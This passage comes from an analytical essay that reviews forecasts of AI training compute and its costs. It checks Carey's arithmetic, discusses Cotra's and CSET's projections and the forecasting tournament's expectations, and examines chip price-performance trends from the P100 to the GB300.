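| One tenfold rise in cost | 1.13 to 1.39 | 1.05 to 1.28 |
| Private ceiling, $20 billion | 3.7 to 4.6 | 3.5 to 4.2 |
| Government ceiling, $200 billion | 4.9 to 6.0 | 4.5 to 5.5 |
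| Government ceiling with hardware 1,000 times cheaper | 8.2 to 10.2 | 7.7 to 9.3 |

The first number in each range assumes the slower fall in prices. The correct results can be checked by comparing the compute the budget buys with the compute the trend requires. When spending reaches the private ceiling after 3.5 years, it has grown 2,000-fold and computing has become 1.95 times cheaper, so the budget buys 3,900 times the original compute. Compute that doubles every 3.5 months also grows 3,900-fold in that time. With Carey's 3.7 years, the trend requires 7,000 times the original compute, but the budget buys only about 4,100 times.

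The correction brings the private and government ceilings forward by three to six months, and the longest estimate by ten months. The error is small because compute was growing almost exactly tenfold a year. At exactly tenfold growth, the number of years per tenfold increase and the number of tenfold increases per year would both have been 1, and Carey's formula would have given the right answer.

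Uncertainty about the starting cost matters more. Each tenfold error in it moves every date by 1.05 to 1.28 years. OpenAI said that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars and that the amortized cost was "much lower", which would imply a starting cost below Carey's $10 million. At $1 million, companies would have 4.5 to 5.5 years left. Epoch AI's data list a cost of only $600,000 for AlphaGo Zero, but for about 250 times less compute than OpenAI counted, so the two figures cannot describe the same work. A company that had to buy all the chips for a run would reach its ceiling sooner, since buying them costs 10 to 100 times the amortized cost, according to Cottier and colleagues.

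### What the dates apply to

Carey called his figures upper bounds on how long compute could keep growing about tenfold a year. That trend could end sooner, for example if AI research turned out to be less economically useful than expected. After it ended, he expected compute to keep growing slowly as hardware improved.

His calculation therefore does not imply that compute or spending would stop growing after 3.5 to 10 years. That range is how long compute could have kept doubling every 3.5 months. If it had instead doubled every six months, which is still fast, then with the same starting cost, prices and ceilings, companies could have sustained the growth for 6.4 to 9.4 years and the government for 8.3 to 12.2.

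The trend's duration mattered to Carey because of how much compute it would add. He compared the projected runs with estimates of the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, which might be enough to reach adult human ability if the AI learned as efficiently as a person. The estimates ranged over more than eleven orders of magnitude, with a median of about 7 million petaflop/s-days. By his figures, the trend would pass the median in about 3.5 years, well before companies ran out of money. With the corrected arithmetic, the largest private run would be 7.3 million petaflop/s-days, just above the median. He thought general AI might need more or less compute than this, and that matching an estimate of the brain's compute would not be sufficient without good algorithms.

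### Brockman's five years

Brockman's forecast came two weeks before Carey's. In the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he describes compute doubling every 3.5 months and adds that "we expect this to continue for the next five years" with proven hardware technologies. His comparison to a phone battery shows that he expected growth to continue at that full rate. If a battery that lasts a day had improved as much as AI compute had since 2012, he said, it would last 800 years, and five years later it would last 100 million years. That is another 125,000-fold increase, close to the roughly 145,000-fold increase that five years of doubling every 3.5 months would give.

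Brockman's written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, is more cautious. In it he expected "substantial increases in compute each year for at least the next five years", which would also be true if compute grew much more slowly. He based this on the more than 45 hardware startups that OpenAI was tracking and on better ways of using many computers together. Neither version discusses what the runs would cost.

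Carey answered in a footnote that this was "a bold prediction according to my models". At his starting cost, a run 145,000 times as large would have cost between $80 billion and $550 billion after five years, depending on the price trend. To keep it at $20 billion, price-performance would have had to improve 72-fold over that period, but the faster of his two trends gave 18-fold. If AlphaGo Zero had cost only $1 million, a 7-fold improvement would have been enough. So they disagreed partly about how much AlphaGo Zero had cost, and neither had the accounts for it.

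The new chips might not have helped for long, either. In *Alignment Newsletter #38* (2018), Rohin Shah summarized a post by Kythe, who argued that researchers had gained a great deal by moving to GPUs and then to custom chips such as TPUs, and probably could not repeat such gains. Brockman's startups could make chips better at the same arithmetic, but researchers had already made the gain from moving neural networks off general-purpose processors.

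### Growth in inputs as bad news

Garfinkel argued that OpenAI's chart, which might naturally suggest that human-level AI was closer than people had thought, could just as well mean it was further away. As Shah summarized the argument, people already knew how much AI had improved, so learning that this had taken an enormous increase in compute should lower their estimate of what extra compute can do. Progress would also slow down when the growth in compute ended, since such growth could not last for decades.

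Brockman testified that Moore's law would have increased compute about 12-fold in the period when it actually grew 300,000-fold. Someone who had assumed Moore's-law growth would have attributed the progress since 2012 to a little over one tenfold increase in compute. There had been about five and a half, so each had produced only a fifth as much progress as this person believed. If spending then stopped growing, the next tenfold increase would take 4 to 12 years instead of one year, based on Carey's price figures.

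Shah replied that the right conclusion depends on how one forecasts AI. Some people assume that human-level AI requires a certain amount of compute, which they might estimate from the brain. For them, faster growth brings the date closer. Others extrapolate from how quickly AI's abilities have been improving. Their forecasts already include the effect of compute, so the faster growth changes little, except that progress might slow when compute growth does, which moves their predicted dates somewhat later.

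Garfinkel's argument also assumes that the progress people had seen required the compute of the largest runs. But some of the most important results used little compute. OpenAI listed several, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind later language models. Training the transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero. To the extent that progress came from work like this, the 300,000-fold increase is weaker evidence about the value of compute than Garfinkel suggested. He was right that compute could not keep growing tenfold a year. How much progress would slow afterward depended on how far the growth rate fell, and so on how much companies would be willing to spend.

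### Where the ceilings came from

The weakest part of Carey's calculation is how he chose the spending ceilings. He based them on what governments and companies had spent on earlier large projects, not on how much a training run might earn for whoever paid for it.

The government ceiling is too high even as a measure of what the precedents cost. Carey's 1% for the Manhattan Project compares three years of costs with a single year's GDP. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* found in 2009 that the Manhattan and Apollo programs each took 0.4% of GDP in their most expensive years. Using 0.4% lowers the ceiling to $80 billion, but the trend is so fast that it would reach this ceiling only five or six months sooner.

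A bigger problem is that the cost of the bomb is only a lower bound on what the government would have paid for it. The first estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but by 1946 the project had cost $2.2 billion, 15 times as much. Congressional leaders who knew almost nothing about the project had given officials what the Service describes as essentially a "blank check".

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program did not have to make money. The government was the only customer for both, and it paid for the first because it feared Germany and the second because it feared the Soviet Union. The Congressional Research Service gave this as a reason not to use them as models for energy research, which has to produce technology that private buyers want. The same point applies to a company training a model to sell, since it also has to attract buyers.

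Research budgets are a closer comparison, but they are also a poor guide to the most a company might spend on a training run. Assuming that one experiment could take a whole year's research budget was generous by the standards of 2018. But Amazon and Google set those budgets according to what they expected research to earn, and they could raise them if their expectations changed. A company that expected $100 billion in profit from a training run would have good reason to spend more than $20 billion on it, and might borrow money or sell shares if it did not have enough.

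A ceiling based on expected returns would have been very hard to estimate in 2018, and it might have been lower than Carey's. AlphaGo Zero played Go and had no customers. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that the media attention it attracted may have justified its cost, but that is a weak reason to spend a thousand times more. Estimates of the ceiling would have ranged from perhaps tens of millions of dollars, if the models stayed research projects, to hundreds of billions, if they could do a large share of people's work.

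Carey wrote that extremely powerful AI could produce enough economic growth to justify huge investments, but he treated this as an extreme scenario that would matter only if the trend lasted more than about a decade. Yet his comparison with the brain suggested that within about 3.5 years companies might match the compute a human brain uses while a person grows up. If investors had believed that a training run of that size could produce human-level AI, they would have had a reason to spend far more than $20 billion just when his calculation assumed they would stop increasing their spending.

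## Signs of a slowdown and two-part forecasts, 2019 to 2023

In July 2019, Jérôme Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, told a conference that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most compute they could afford for one experiment. He thought compute would keep growing, but that growth of tenfold a year was "just not possible" (VentureBeat, 2019). In a December interview with Wired, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP*, he said an experiment might cost seven figures at the time, but it was not going to get to "nine or 10 figures, it's not possible, nobody can afford that".

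Most people who had done the arithmetic would have agreed that compute could not keep growing tenfold a year. Carey had given that trend ten more years at most. Pesenti's claim that no experiment would cost $100 million was much bolder. Starting from $1 million to $10 million, tenfold annual growth would reach $100 million in one or two years, and Carey's ceiling for a private company was 200 times higher than that. Pesenti also did not say whether he meant the cost of buying the chips or the far lower amortized cost of a run.

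Pesenti's evidence was probably Facebook's own budget. The company used AI to choose ads and moderate posts, and he presumably saw no model that would earn back $100 million by doing this better. That is good evidence of the returns Facebook expected in 2019, but weak evidence of what a buyer with a more valuable use for the model would pay.

### The price of a lower error rate

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) tried to estimate what further progress would require in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They collected 1,058 papers in five areas, from image recognition to translation, and compared error rates with the compute the systems used. They counted halving the error rate as doubling performance.

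In theory, the compute needed to train a deep network rises with at least the fourth power of its performance. A deep network works best with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than training examples, so the parameters have to grow in step with the data. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples, so twice the data takes four times the compute. The error falls at best in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, so halving the error takes at least four times the data and 16 times the compute.

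Real systems did much worse. Thompson and colleagues found that compute on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, rose with the ninth power of performance when they counted the operations in one pass through the network. The exponent was about 14 when they used a less precise estimate based on the hardware and how long it ran. They estimated that the best system of the time, with an error rate of 11.5%, cost about $1 million to train, and that an error rate of 5% would take 100,000 times as much compute and cost about $100 billion.

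That estimate depends heavily on the exponent. Going from 11.5% to 5% is a 2.3-fold improvement, and the table raises 2.3 to each power.

| Exponent | Extra compute for 5% error | Cost, starting from $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (theoretical minimum) | 28× | $28 million |
| 9 (operations per pass) | 1,800× | $1.8 billion |
| 14 (hardware) | 116,000× | $116 billion |

Thompson and colleagues also fitted a curve on which compute grows exponentially with performance. It matched the data about equally well and gave a cost of $10¹⁹, about 100,000 times the world's yearly output. They offered these numbers to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become, and did not expect anyone to reach the targets. All the costs assume the hardware prices of the time. They estimated that three years of better algorithms were equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, though they weren't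 sure this held for the very best systems. If it did, 15 years of algorithmic progress would cover the 100,000-fold gap with no extra spending.

The paper is stronger as an argument for more efficient methods than as a forecast of budgets. A company deciding whether to pay for a larger run need not care about ImageNet. GPT-3, which OpenAI had published two months earlier, could write passable computer code although nobody had set out to teach it to. An error rate on a fixed test doesn't measure what such an ability is worth to a buyer.

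### The missing record-breakers

By 2021 growth in the compute of the largest training runs seemed to have slowed, as the pessimists had expected. Alexander Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, added the largest runs since 2018 to OpenAI's chart and found none that kept up with the old trend. The compute of the largest run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. A run on the trend line would have needed roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3, and Lyzhov thought such a run would cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

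Lyzhov had to estimate the compute of most of these runs from published descriptions, and readers disputed his figure for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the game StarCraft II. He assumed 12 agents, each trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's TPUs, and got 2 × 10²³ FLOP. An earlier calculation by someone else had assumed 600 agents, each trained for 14 days on 16 TPUs, and got 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to put the trend roughly on track. Lyzhov replied that the 14 days covered the whole project and that the later scientific paper supported his own numbers. Another commenter thought he had confused TPU chips with TPU boards and that the right figure was 6 × 10²² FLOP.

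Lyzhov's reading of AlphaStar seems the better one, and the correction would only make the plateau flatter. But the highest estimate is 40 times the lowest, and the conclusion about whether growth had stopped depended on one unclear sentence in a DeepMind blog post.

### How two runs can make a boom and a plateau

The comparison's starting point was a bigger problem. AlphaGo Master, a version of DeepMind's Go program from January 2017, used 22 times as much compute as any earlier system. AlphaGo Zero, from that October, used about twice as much as AlphaGo Master. Lyzhov counted both runs in his three years of fast growth and started his three slow years right after them.

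An invented example shows how this affects a chart. Suppose the compute of the largest run keeps doubling every six months, except that one company once pays for a run 32 times larger than the trend would predict, which is equal to five extra doublings. The table shows how often the record appears to double in the three years before and the three years after that run.

| Period | Doublings on the steady trend | Effect of the outlier | Doublings of the record | Lyzhov's count |
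| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three years up to the outlier | 6 | +5 | 11 | about 10 |
| Three years after it | 6 | −5 | 1 | less than 1 |

The steady trend takes two and a half years to catch up with the outlier, and no project sets a record during that time. A line fitted to the five years up to the outlier would give a doubling time of four months instead of six. Growth looks like a boom if a chart ends with the outlier and like a plateau if it starts there, even though only one project departed from the trend.

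Sevilla and colleagues, whose full dataset had over 100 systems, found that compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022. They also analyzed record-setting systems separately. Without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the compute records since 2016 doubled every 7.5 months, and a straight line on a logarithmic chart explained 93% of the variation. With those two systems included, the line explained only 66%, and the doubling time was longer, though their table gives it as 8.5 months and their text as about a year.

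In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates, this time following every model that was among the ten largest at its release. It concluded that the two AlphaGo runs "single-handedly warp the trend". Growth since 2018 was 3.3× a year (doubling every 7 months) with those runs included and 4.2× a year (doubling every 5.8 months) without them. Lyzhov's comparison had implied less than 1.3× a year.

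Compute for the ten largest models grew 6.9× a year from 2010 to June 2020, then grew more slowly. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments used very little of the available hardware, so researchers could scale them up quickly by using more of it. Above roughly 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build.

Epoch AI left the two runs out because most of their compute went into simulating games of Go to produce training data, which was unusual for machine learning. That is a fair reason when estimating how fast typical large runs grow, but it doesn't apply to forecasting what companies will pay, because DeepMind paid for both runs. Someone looking for evidence of a spending ceiling in 2018 should have kept them in.

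### Cotra's curves

Anyone who forecasts compute by extending its trend has to estimate when the trend will end, which depends on prices and budgets. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, forecast prices and budgets separately in a draft report posted in September 2020. She wanted to know when someone could afford to train transformative AI, which she pictured as a model able to do almost everything a remote worker can, including scientific research. She estimated how much compute this would take from several "biological anchors", such as the computation done by a human brain, and then forecast how much compute the largest training run would use in each year.

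Her curves start in 2025, with a run that costs $1 billion:

> $1 billion × 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

From then on the price of compute halves every 2.5 years until a dollar buys 10²⁴ FLOP, around 2078 at that rate. Spending doubles every two years at first and later levels off at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which she expected to grow 3% a year. A separate curve for algorithmic efficiency lowers the compute the model needs.

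Spending thus adds 0.5 doublings a year and falling prices add 0.4, so the compute of the largest run doubles every 13 months. Once spending reaches the cap and grows only as fast as the economy, compute doubles every 27 months. Cotra's numbers imply faster growth up to 2025. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and her largest run of 2025 uses 1,300 times as much, which means a doubling about every six months. Her forecast therefore contains two slowdowns, one in 2025 and one when spending reaches the cap. US GDP was about $23 trillion in 2021, so if spending doubled every two years throughout, it would reach 1% of GDP around 2042.

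Cotra derived the two-year doubling from estimates of what companies would pay for a whole AI project and what share would go to the final run. She based the cap on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, as Carey had. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, she said she had spent most of her time on the compute requirements and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending.

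Readers criticized the cap from both sides. One criticism, in *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, was that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program might be poor guides to spending in 2100. Another reader thought that multinational companies would base their spending on the world economy rather than one country's GDP, which could raise the cap by two or three doublings, or four to six years of growth at Cotra's rate.

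In August 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from the early 2050s to 2040. The reasons she ranked highest were unrelated to prices or budgets. For example, she now thought a model would only have to automate most AI research to have a transformative effect, so it could be smaller. In the discussion that followed, she called the spending boom "pretty unsustainable" unless it led to transformative AI. She wrote that by the 2040s or 2050s, developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would find it hard to keep increasing their spending. Her 2020 curve reached $10 billion much earlier, around 2032.

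### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole method in 2021. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), he did not trust the estimates of how much compute human-level AI would take. He also expected researchers to find a new approach that would make those estimates irrelevant, and he thought no smooth curve for algorithmic progress could represent such a change.

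This doesn't directly change the price and spending curves. Cotra could have correctly forecast how many FLOP a company would buy in 2040 and still have been wrong about what those FLOP could do. But a new approach could still affect spending, since buyers would pay more for a run if they expected more from it.

According to the 2026 retrospective, no such new approach had appeared and progress had mostly followed the measured trends. It finds that Cotra's largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve about 30% a year. Later estimates put the improvement at 200% a year. This only partly answers Yudkowsky, who was wrong to expect a break with existing methods but right that research would bring the date forward.

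### CSET's dates

In January 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published *AI and Compute*, a report with the same title as OpenAI's article. Lohn and Musser (2022) took OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time and asked when it would become impossible to sustain. They projected prices but not spending, which they calculated as the amount needed to continue the trend.

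At Google's advertised prices, a petaflop/s-day of compute cost about $450. Following the trend would have meant a run of just over one million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021, at a cost of more than $450 million. At constant prices, the cost of a run would pass that of the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023, that of the Apollo program in October 2024, and US GDP in June 2026. If the price of compute halved every four years, the cost would pass GDP in November 2026, and if it halved every two years, in May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest.

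Their figure for the Apollo program's annual cost, 2.2% of GDP or about $450 billion today, is too high. The Congressional Research Service gives 0.4% of GDP for the program's most expensive year. The 2.2% looks like a share of federal spending. With 0.4%, the trend would pass Apollo's cost in early 2024, about eight months earlier, so the mistake hardly matters.

CSET also calculated when the world would run out of chips. It estimated that about 35 million AI chips a year went into data centers and that each lasted three years. On the trend line, a single run in December 2025 would need every one of those chips for the full three years. With ten times as many chips, the date would be December 2026. Lohn and Musser thought that communication between chips might become the hardest problem before then. The largest models no longer fit on one chip, so the chips have to exchange results constantly,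 and at some scale this takes up too much of the time.

They noticed that the trend might already have ended. GPT-3 had used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, compared with 20,000 on the trend line. They estimated that a trillion-parameter model, about twice the size of the largest model Nvidia and Microsoft had announced, would cost $19.2 million and would have been a year behind the trend in October 2021. All of their dates start from the trend line, which was more than 20 times higher. If the projection starts from the $19.2 million run instead, with compute doubling every six months and prices constant, the cost passes that of the Higgs search in mid-2026 and US GDP around the start of 2032.

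Lohn and Musser's forecast was more accurate when they based it on model size instead of the trend. They imagined GPT-4 as a hundred times larger than GPT-3 and calculated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days and cost about $200 million. Epoch AI estimates that the real GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about half that much compute.

### Carey's method with a slower trend

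Also in 2022, members of the group that became Epoch AI reran Carey's calculation with a doubling time of six months, under three scenarios. In the pessimistic scenario, which they weighted at 75%, compute becomes ten times cheaper every 12 years, and the trend can last about 8 more years. In the middle scenario, weighted at 20%, compute becomes ten times cheaper every 7 years, and the trend can last about 12 more years, including 3 from specialized chips. In the optimistic scenario, weighted at 5%, compute becomes ten times cheaper every 4 years, and the trend can last about 18 more years, including 6 from specialized chips.

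All three imply that spending on the largest run can grow about 14,000-fold. That is roughly the increase from $14 million to Carey's government ceiling of $200 billion, so the main change from his forecast was the slower trend. Sevilla and colleagues had also found that the training compute of big companies' large models, taken separately, doubled about every 10 months. At that pace the pessimistic scenario would last about 15 years instead of 8.

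| Forecast | Price of compute | Spending on the largest run | Limit | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025; price halves every 2.5 years | $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every 2 years | 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which grows 3% a year | Limit around 2042; transformative AI in the early 2050s (2040 in her 2022 update) |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | $450 per petaflop/s-day; constant, or halves every 4 or 2 years | What a 3.4-month doubling requires: over $450 million at the end of 2021 | US GDP; all data-center AI chips for three years | GDP from June 2026 to May 2027; chips in December 2025 or 2026 |
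| Rerun of Carey, 2022 | Falls tenfold every 12, 7 or 4 years | What a 6-month doubling requires | Carey's ceiling | Around 2030, 2034 or 2040 |

Simulations based on the rerun put the largest run at about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, a fifth of Cotra's figure, and about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030, five times hers. The 2030 figure was higher because the fast trend continued in most simulations, whereas Cotra assumed spending growth would slow in 2025. At Cotra's prices, the simulated 2030 run would cost about $29 billion.

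### Expectations just before ChatGPT

Most forecasters thought Cotra's starting figure was too high, and *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* raised the same objection. Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of these, 80 were "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions and 89 were experts in fields related to existential risk. Some of the tournament's questions matched Cotra's inputs. The median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the most aggressive was $70 million. The median forecasts also implied that spending would double only every 8.4 years and the price of compute would halve every 4.1 years. At that rate of spending growth, the largest run would not cost $1 billion until about 2065. The forecasters made their last updates on October 31, a month before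 OpenAI released ChatGPT.

CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, a 2023 follow-up to the CSET report, reported that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing and that the compute used to train them was growing more slowly. Lohn had used Epoch AI's data and found that growth slowed after about 2017. Epoch AI found much the same slowdown, to 4.2× a year, but at that rate compute still grows 1,300-fold in five years.

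## What happened to chip price-performance, 2016 to 2026

The forecasts from 2018 to 2022 put the yearly gain in computing per dollar anywhere from zero to 78%. Epoch AI later measured a gain of about 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years, for the AI chips bought from 2023 to the end of 2025. Most forecasters had expected less. But this is a gain in peak speed, in whichever number format suits each chip best. In a fixed 32-bit format, Nvidia's GB300 from 2025 does only about 1.6 times as much computing per dollar as its P100 from 2016.

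### What a dollar bought

For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the combined performance of the chips sold by the money spent on them:

> performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

The data cover 24 chips. Performance is measured in peak bit-operations per second. Prices are in 2025 dollars and cover the chip or module but not the rest of the server.

The formula weights each chip by its share of the quarter's spending. The table shows this calculation for the last quarter of 2025, with an H100 at its 2025 price set to 1. The GB200 and GB300 belong to Blackwell, the generation Nvidia introduced after the H100, and Trainium2 is Amazon's own chip.

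| Chip | Spending (billions) | Performance per dollar | Spending × performance per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 and H200 | $0.61 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| GB200 | $15.51 | 1.76 | 27.3 |
| GB300 | $32.03 | 2.33 | 74.6 |
| Trainium2 | $1.34 | 4.38 | 5.9 |
| TPU v6e | $1.63 | 5.88 | 9.6 |
| Others | $9.00 | 2.42 | 21.8 |
| All | $60.12 | 2.33 | 139.8 |

Google's TPU v6e offered two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, but it accounted for less than 3% of the spending, so it barely affected the spending-weighted average. A simple average of the six rows would have been 2.96.

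The gain came in one burst, after Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived. From 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar grew only 6% a year, because most of the money went to H100s, whose price barely fell, from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024. Chinese buyers were also getting the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. It delivered about a third as much performance per dollar as an H100 and accounted for a tenth of all spending in the third quarter of 2024. By the end of 2025, Blackwell accounted for 79% of spending, and performance per dollar had been roughly doubling each year. Chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024.

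The 49% is the slope of a line fitted through this uneven curve. Between the first quarter and the last, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold in 2.75 years, or about 40% a year. Both growth rates lie inside Epoch AI's 90% interval of 36% to 66%. But three years of data with only one change of chip generation are weak evidence for a long-run trend.

### From the P100 to the GB300

A longer comparison gives much the same rate. In 2025 dollars, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as a P100 did at its launch in 2016, and it performs about 200 times as many bit-operations per second. It is therefore about 37 times more cost-effective, which over nine years is again an improvement of 49% a year.

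Nvidia's published specifications allow a rough split of the 200-fold gain in speed. The P100 had 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimeters of silicon. The GB300 has 208 billion on about 1,600 square millimeters, spread across two pieces of silicon (dies) that work as one chip.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Larger chip area | 2.6× |
| More transistors per square millimeter | 5.2× |
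| Faster clock | 1.5× |
| Specialized matrix units | 6.6× |
| Extra speed in a 4-bit format | 1.5× |
| All together | about 200× |

The matrix units contributed the most. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and an ordinary processing core does this one multiplication and addition at a time. In 2017 Nvidia added matrix units it calls tensor cores. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, describe the first version as multiplying two 4×4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and adding a third, which takes 64 multiply-and-add steps, in one clock cycle. Because one instruction covers many steps, the chip needs less circuitry to fetch and schedule them, so the same number of transistors can do more arithmetic.

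The contribution of number formats looks small in the table because bit-operations already correct for most of it. Cutting the bits in half and doubling the operations leaves the product unchanged. The GB300 does 2,500 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 15,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. That is six times as many operations, but only 1.5 times as many bit-operations. (The gain exceeds fourfold because a multiplier's circuit shrinks roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles.)

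So measured progress depends heavily on the format. This table compares the two chips' peak speeds in trillions of operations per second, using the 5.5-fold price increase throughout.

| Measure | P100 | GB300 | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit, ordinary cores | 9.3 | about 80 | 8.6× | 1.6× | 5% |
| 16-bit | 18.7 | 2,500 | 134× | 24× | 42% |
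| Fastest format (16-bit on the P100, 4-bit on the GB300) | 18.7 | 15,000 | 800× | 146× | 74% |
| Bit-operations | 299 | 60,000 | 200× | 37× | 49% |

Hardly anyone now trains large networks on ordinary 32-bit cores, so the 5% is a poor measure of how much cheaper training became. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that computing per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, or grew 32% a year, across 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. For GPUs popular in machine learning research, it doubled every 2.07 years. After 2016 Nvidia used its new transistors mainly for matrix units and charged much more per chip, so ordinary 32-bit performance nearly stopped getting cheaper.

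Del Sozzo and colleagues count 32-bit speed differently, by including the tensor cores. They find that 16-bit speed in Nvidia's data center chips doubled every 1.43 years and 32-bit speed every 1.67, while release prices doubled about every five years. Subtracting yearly price doublings from yearly speed doublings gives about 41% more 16-bit performance per dollar each year, very close to the table, and 32% more at 32-bit. However, the tensor cores' "32-bit" format, TensorFloat-32, keeps only 19 bits of each number, so even the 32-bit gain comes partly from a shorter format.

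### Gains that can happen again

Chips have little left to gain from shorter number formats. Moving from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would reach a single bit. Each halving also reduces precision. Del Sozzo and colleagues call further improvement from shorter formats implausible. They also criticize "Huang's law", the claim that GPU performance for AI grows much faster than Moore's law, for mixing formats from 16 bits down to 4, which by their estimate nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has credited shorter formats with a factor of 16 in a thousandfold gain over ten years, compared with 2.5 from better manufacturing. Training can still benefit from shorter formats, since developers have only recently moved from 16 bits to 8 and use 4-bit numbers mostly to run finished models.

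Adding matrix units was also largely a one-time gain. Designers can make the units larger and faster, but they can move multiplications to specialized circuits only once.

The machines that print chips can expose only about 850 square millimeters at a time, and the H100's die was already 814. Nvidia got past this limit by joining two dies, and it can join more. But each additional die costs money, so this raises speed per chip far more than speed per dollar.

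Transistor density still improves with each manufacturing generation, though more slowly than before and on more expensive wafers. It's the only large gain in the table that a forecaster could extend for another decade with much confidence, and on its own it supports a rate well below 49%.

### Margins, memory prices and rent

A chip's price depends on what the seller can charge, and Nvidia charges far more than its chips cost to make. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from about 59% in its 2017 fiscal year to about 75% in 2025, which means its prices went from 2.4 times production cost to 4 times. If these company-wide figures are a fair guide to its AI chips, buyers would have got about 1.6 times as much computing per dollar in 2025 had the margin stayed at 59%. Competition could bring the margin back down, but this would be a one-time gain for buyers.

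Google's chips look cheap in Epoch AI's data mainly because the data count them at cost, without a markup like Nvidia's. Epoch AI separately estimated that an Nvidia B200, the chip in the GB200 systems, cost about $6,400 to produce when buyers were paying $30,000 or more. Priced at its production cost, a B200 would offer more bit-operations per dollar than the TPU v6e.

Outside customers can now buy TPUs too, but the advantage is smaller for them. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) reports the first third-party tests of Google's newer TPUv7. According to the summary in *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026), the TPU delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 on one large language model, with both using 8-bit numbers. The September tests covered single requests, not the long sessions with AI agents that customers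 wanted to know about.

Rising memory prices had the opposite effect in 2026. Manufacturers had shifted production toward the fast memory that sits beside AI chips, which made ordinary memory scarce. In January, the market researcher TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by more than half in a single quarter. Memory made up nearly half of the B200's estimated production cost, or about $2,900. If memory prices doubled, a B200 would cost 45% more to make, but Nvidia could cover the increase by raising a $35,000 price by 8%. The same increase would raise Google's costs by a larger percentage, because it pays close to production cost for its chips.

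Rents move more than purchase prices. Advertised rents for an H100 fell from around $8 an hour in 2023 to $2 or $3 in 2025, while the price of buying one fell by 13%. The cost of computing therefore fell to about a third for developers who rented, while Epoch AI's series for buyers was flat and then doubled. When rents rose 30% in early 2026, the H100's design was more than three years old. The chip was gaining value in those months, although cost estimates usually write it down by 28% a year. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

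### Peak speed and useful speed

The share of its peak speed that a chip achieves depends largely on how quickly data reach it, and memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, memory size and bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory) doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. After allowing for rising prices, bandwidth per dollar doubled about once a decade.

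Memory matters most for inference, where a chip with plenty of arithmetic capacity but too little memory spends much of its time waiting for data. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read the model's parameters from memory again. They also have to store working data for every conversation in progress, which takes a lot of space when an AI agent has been working on a task for hours.

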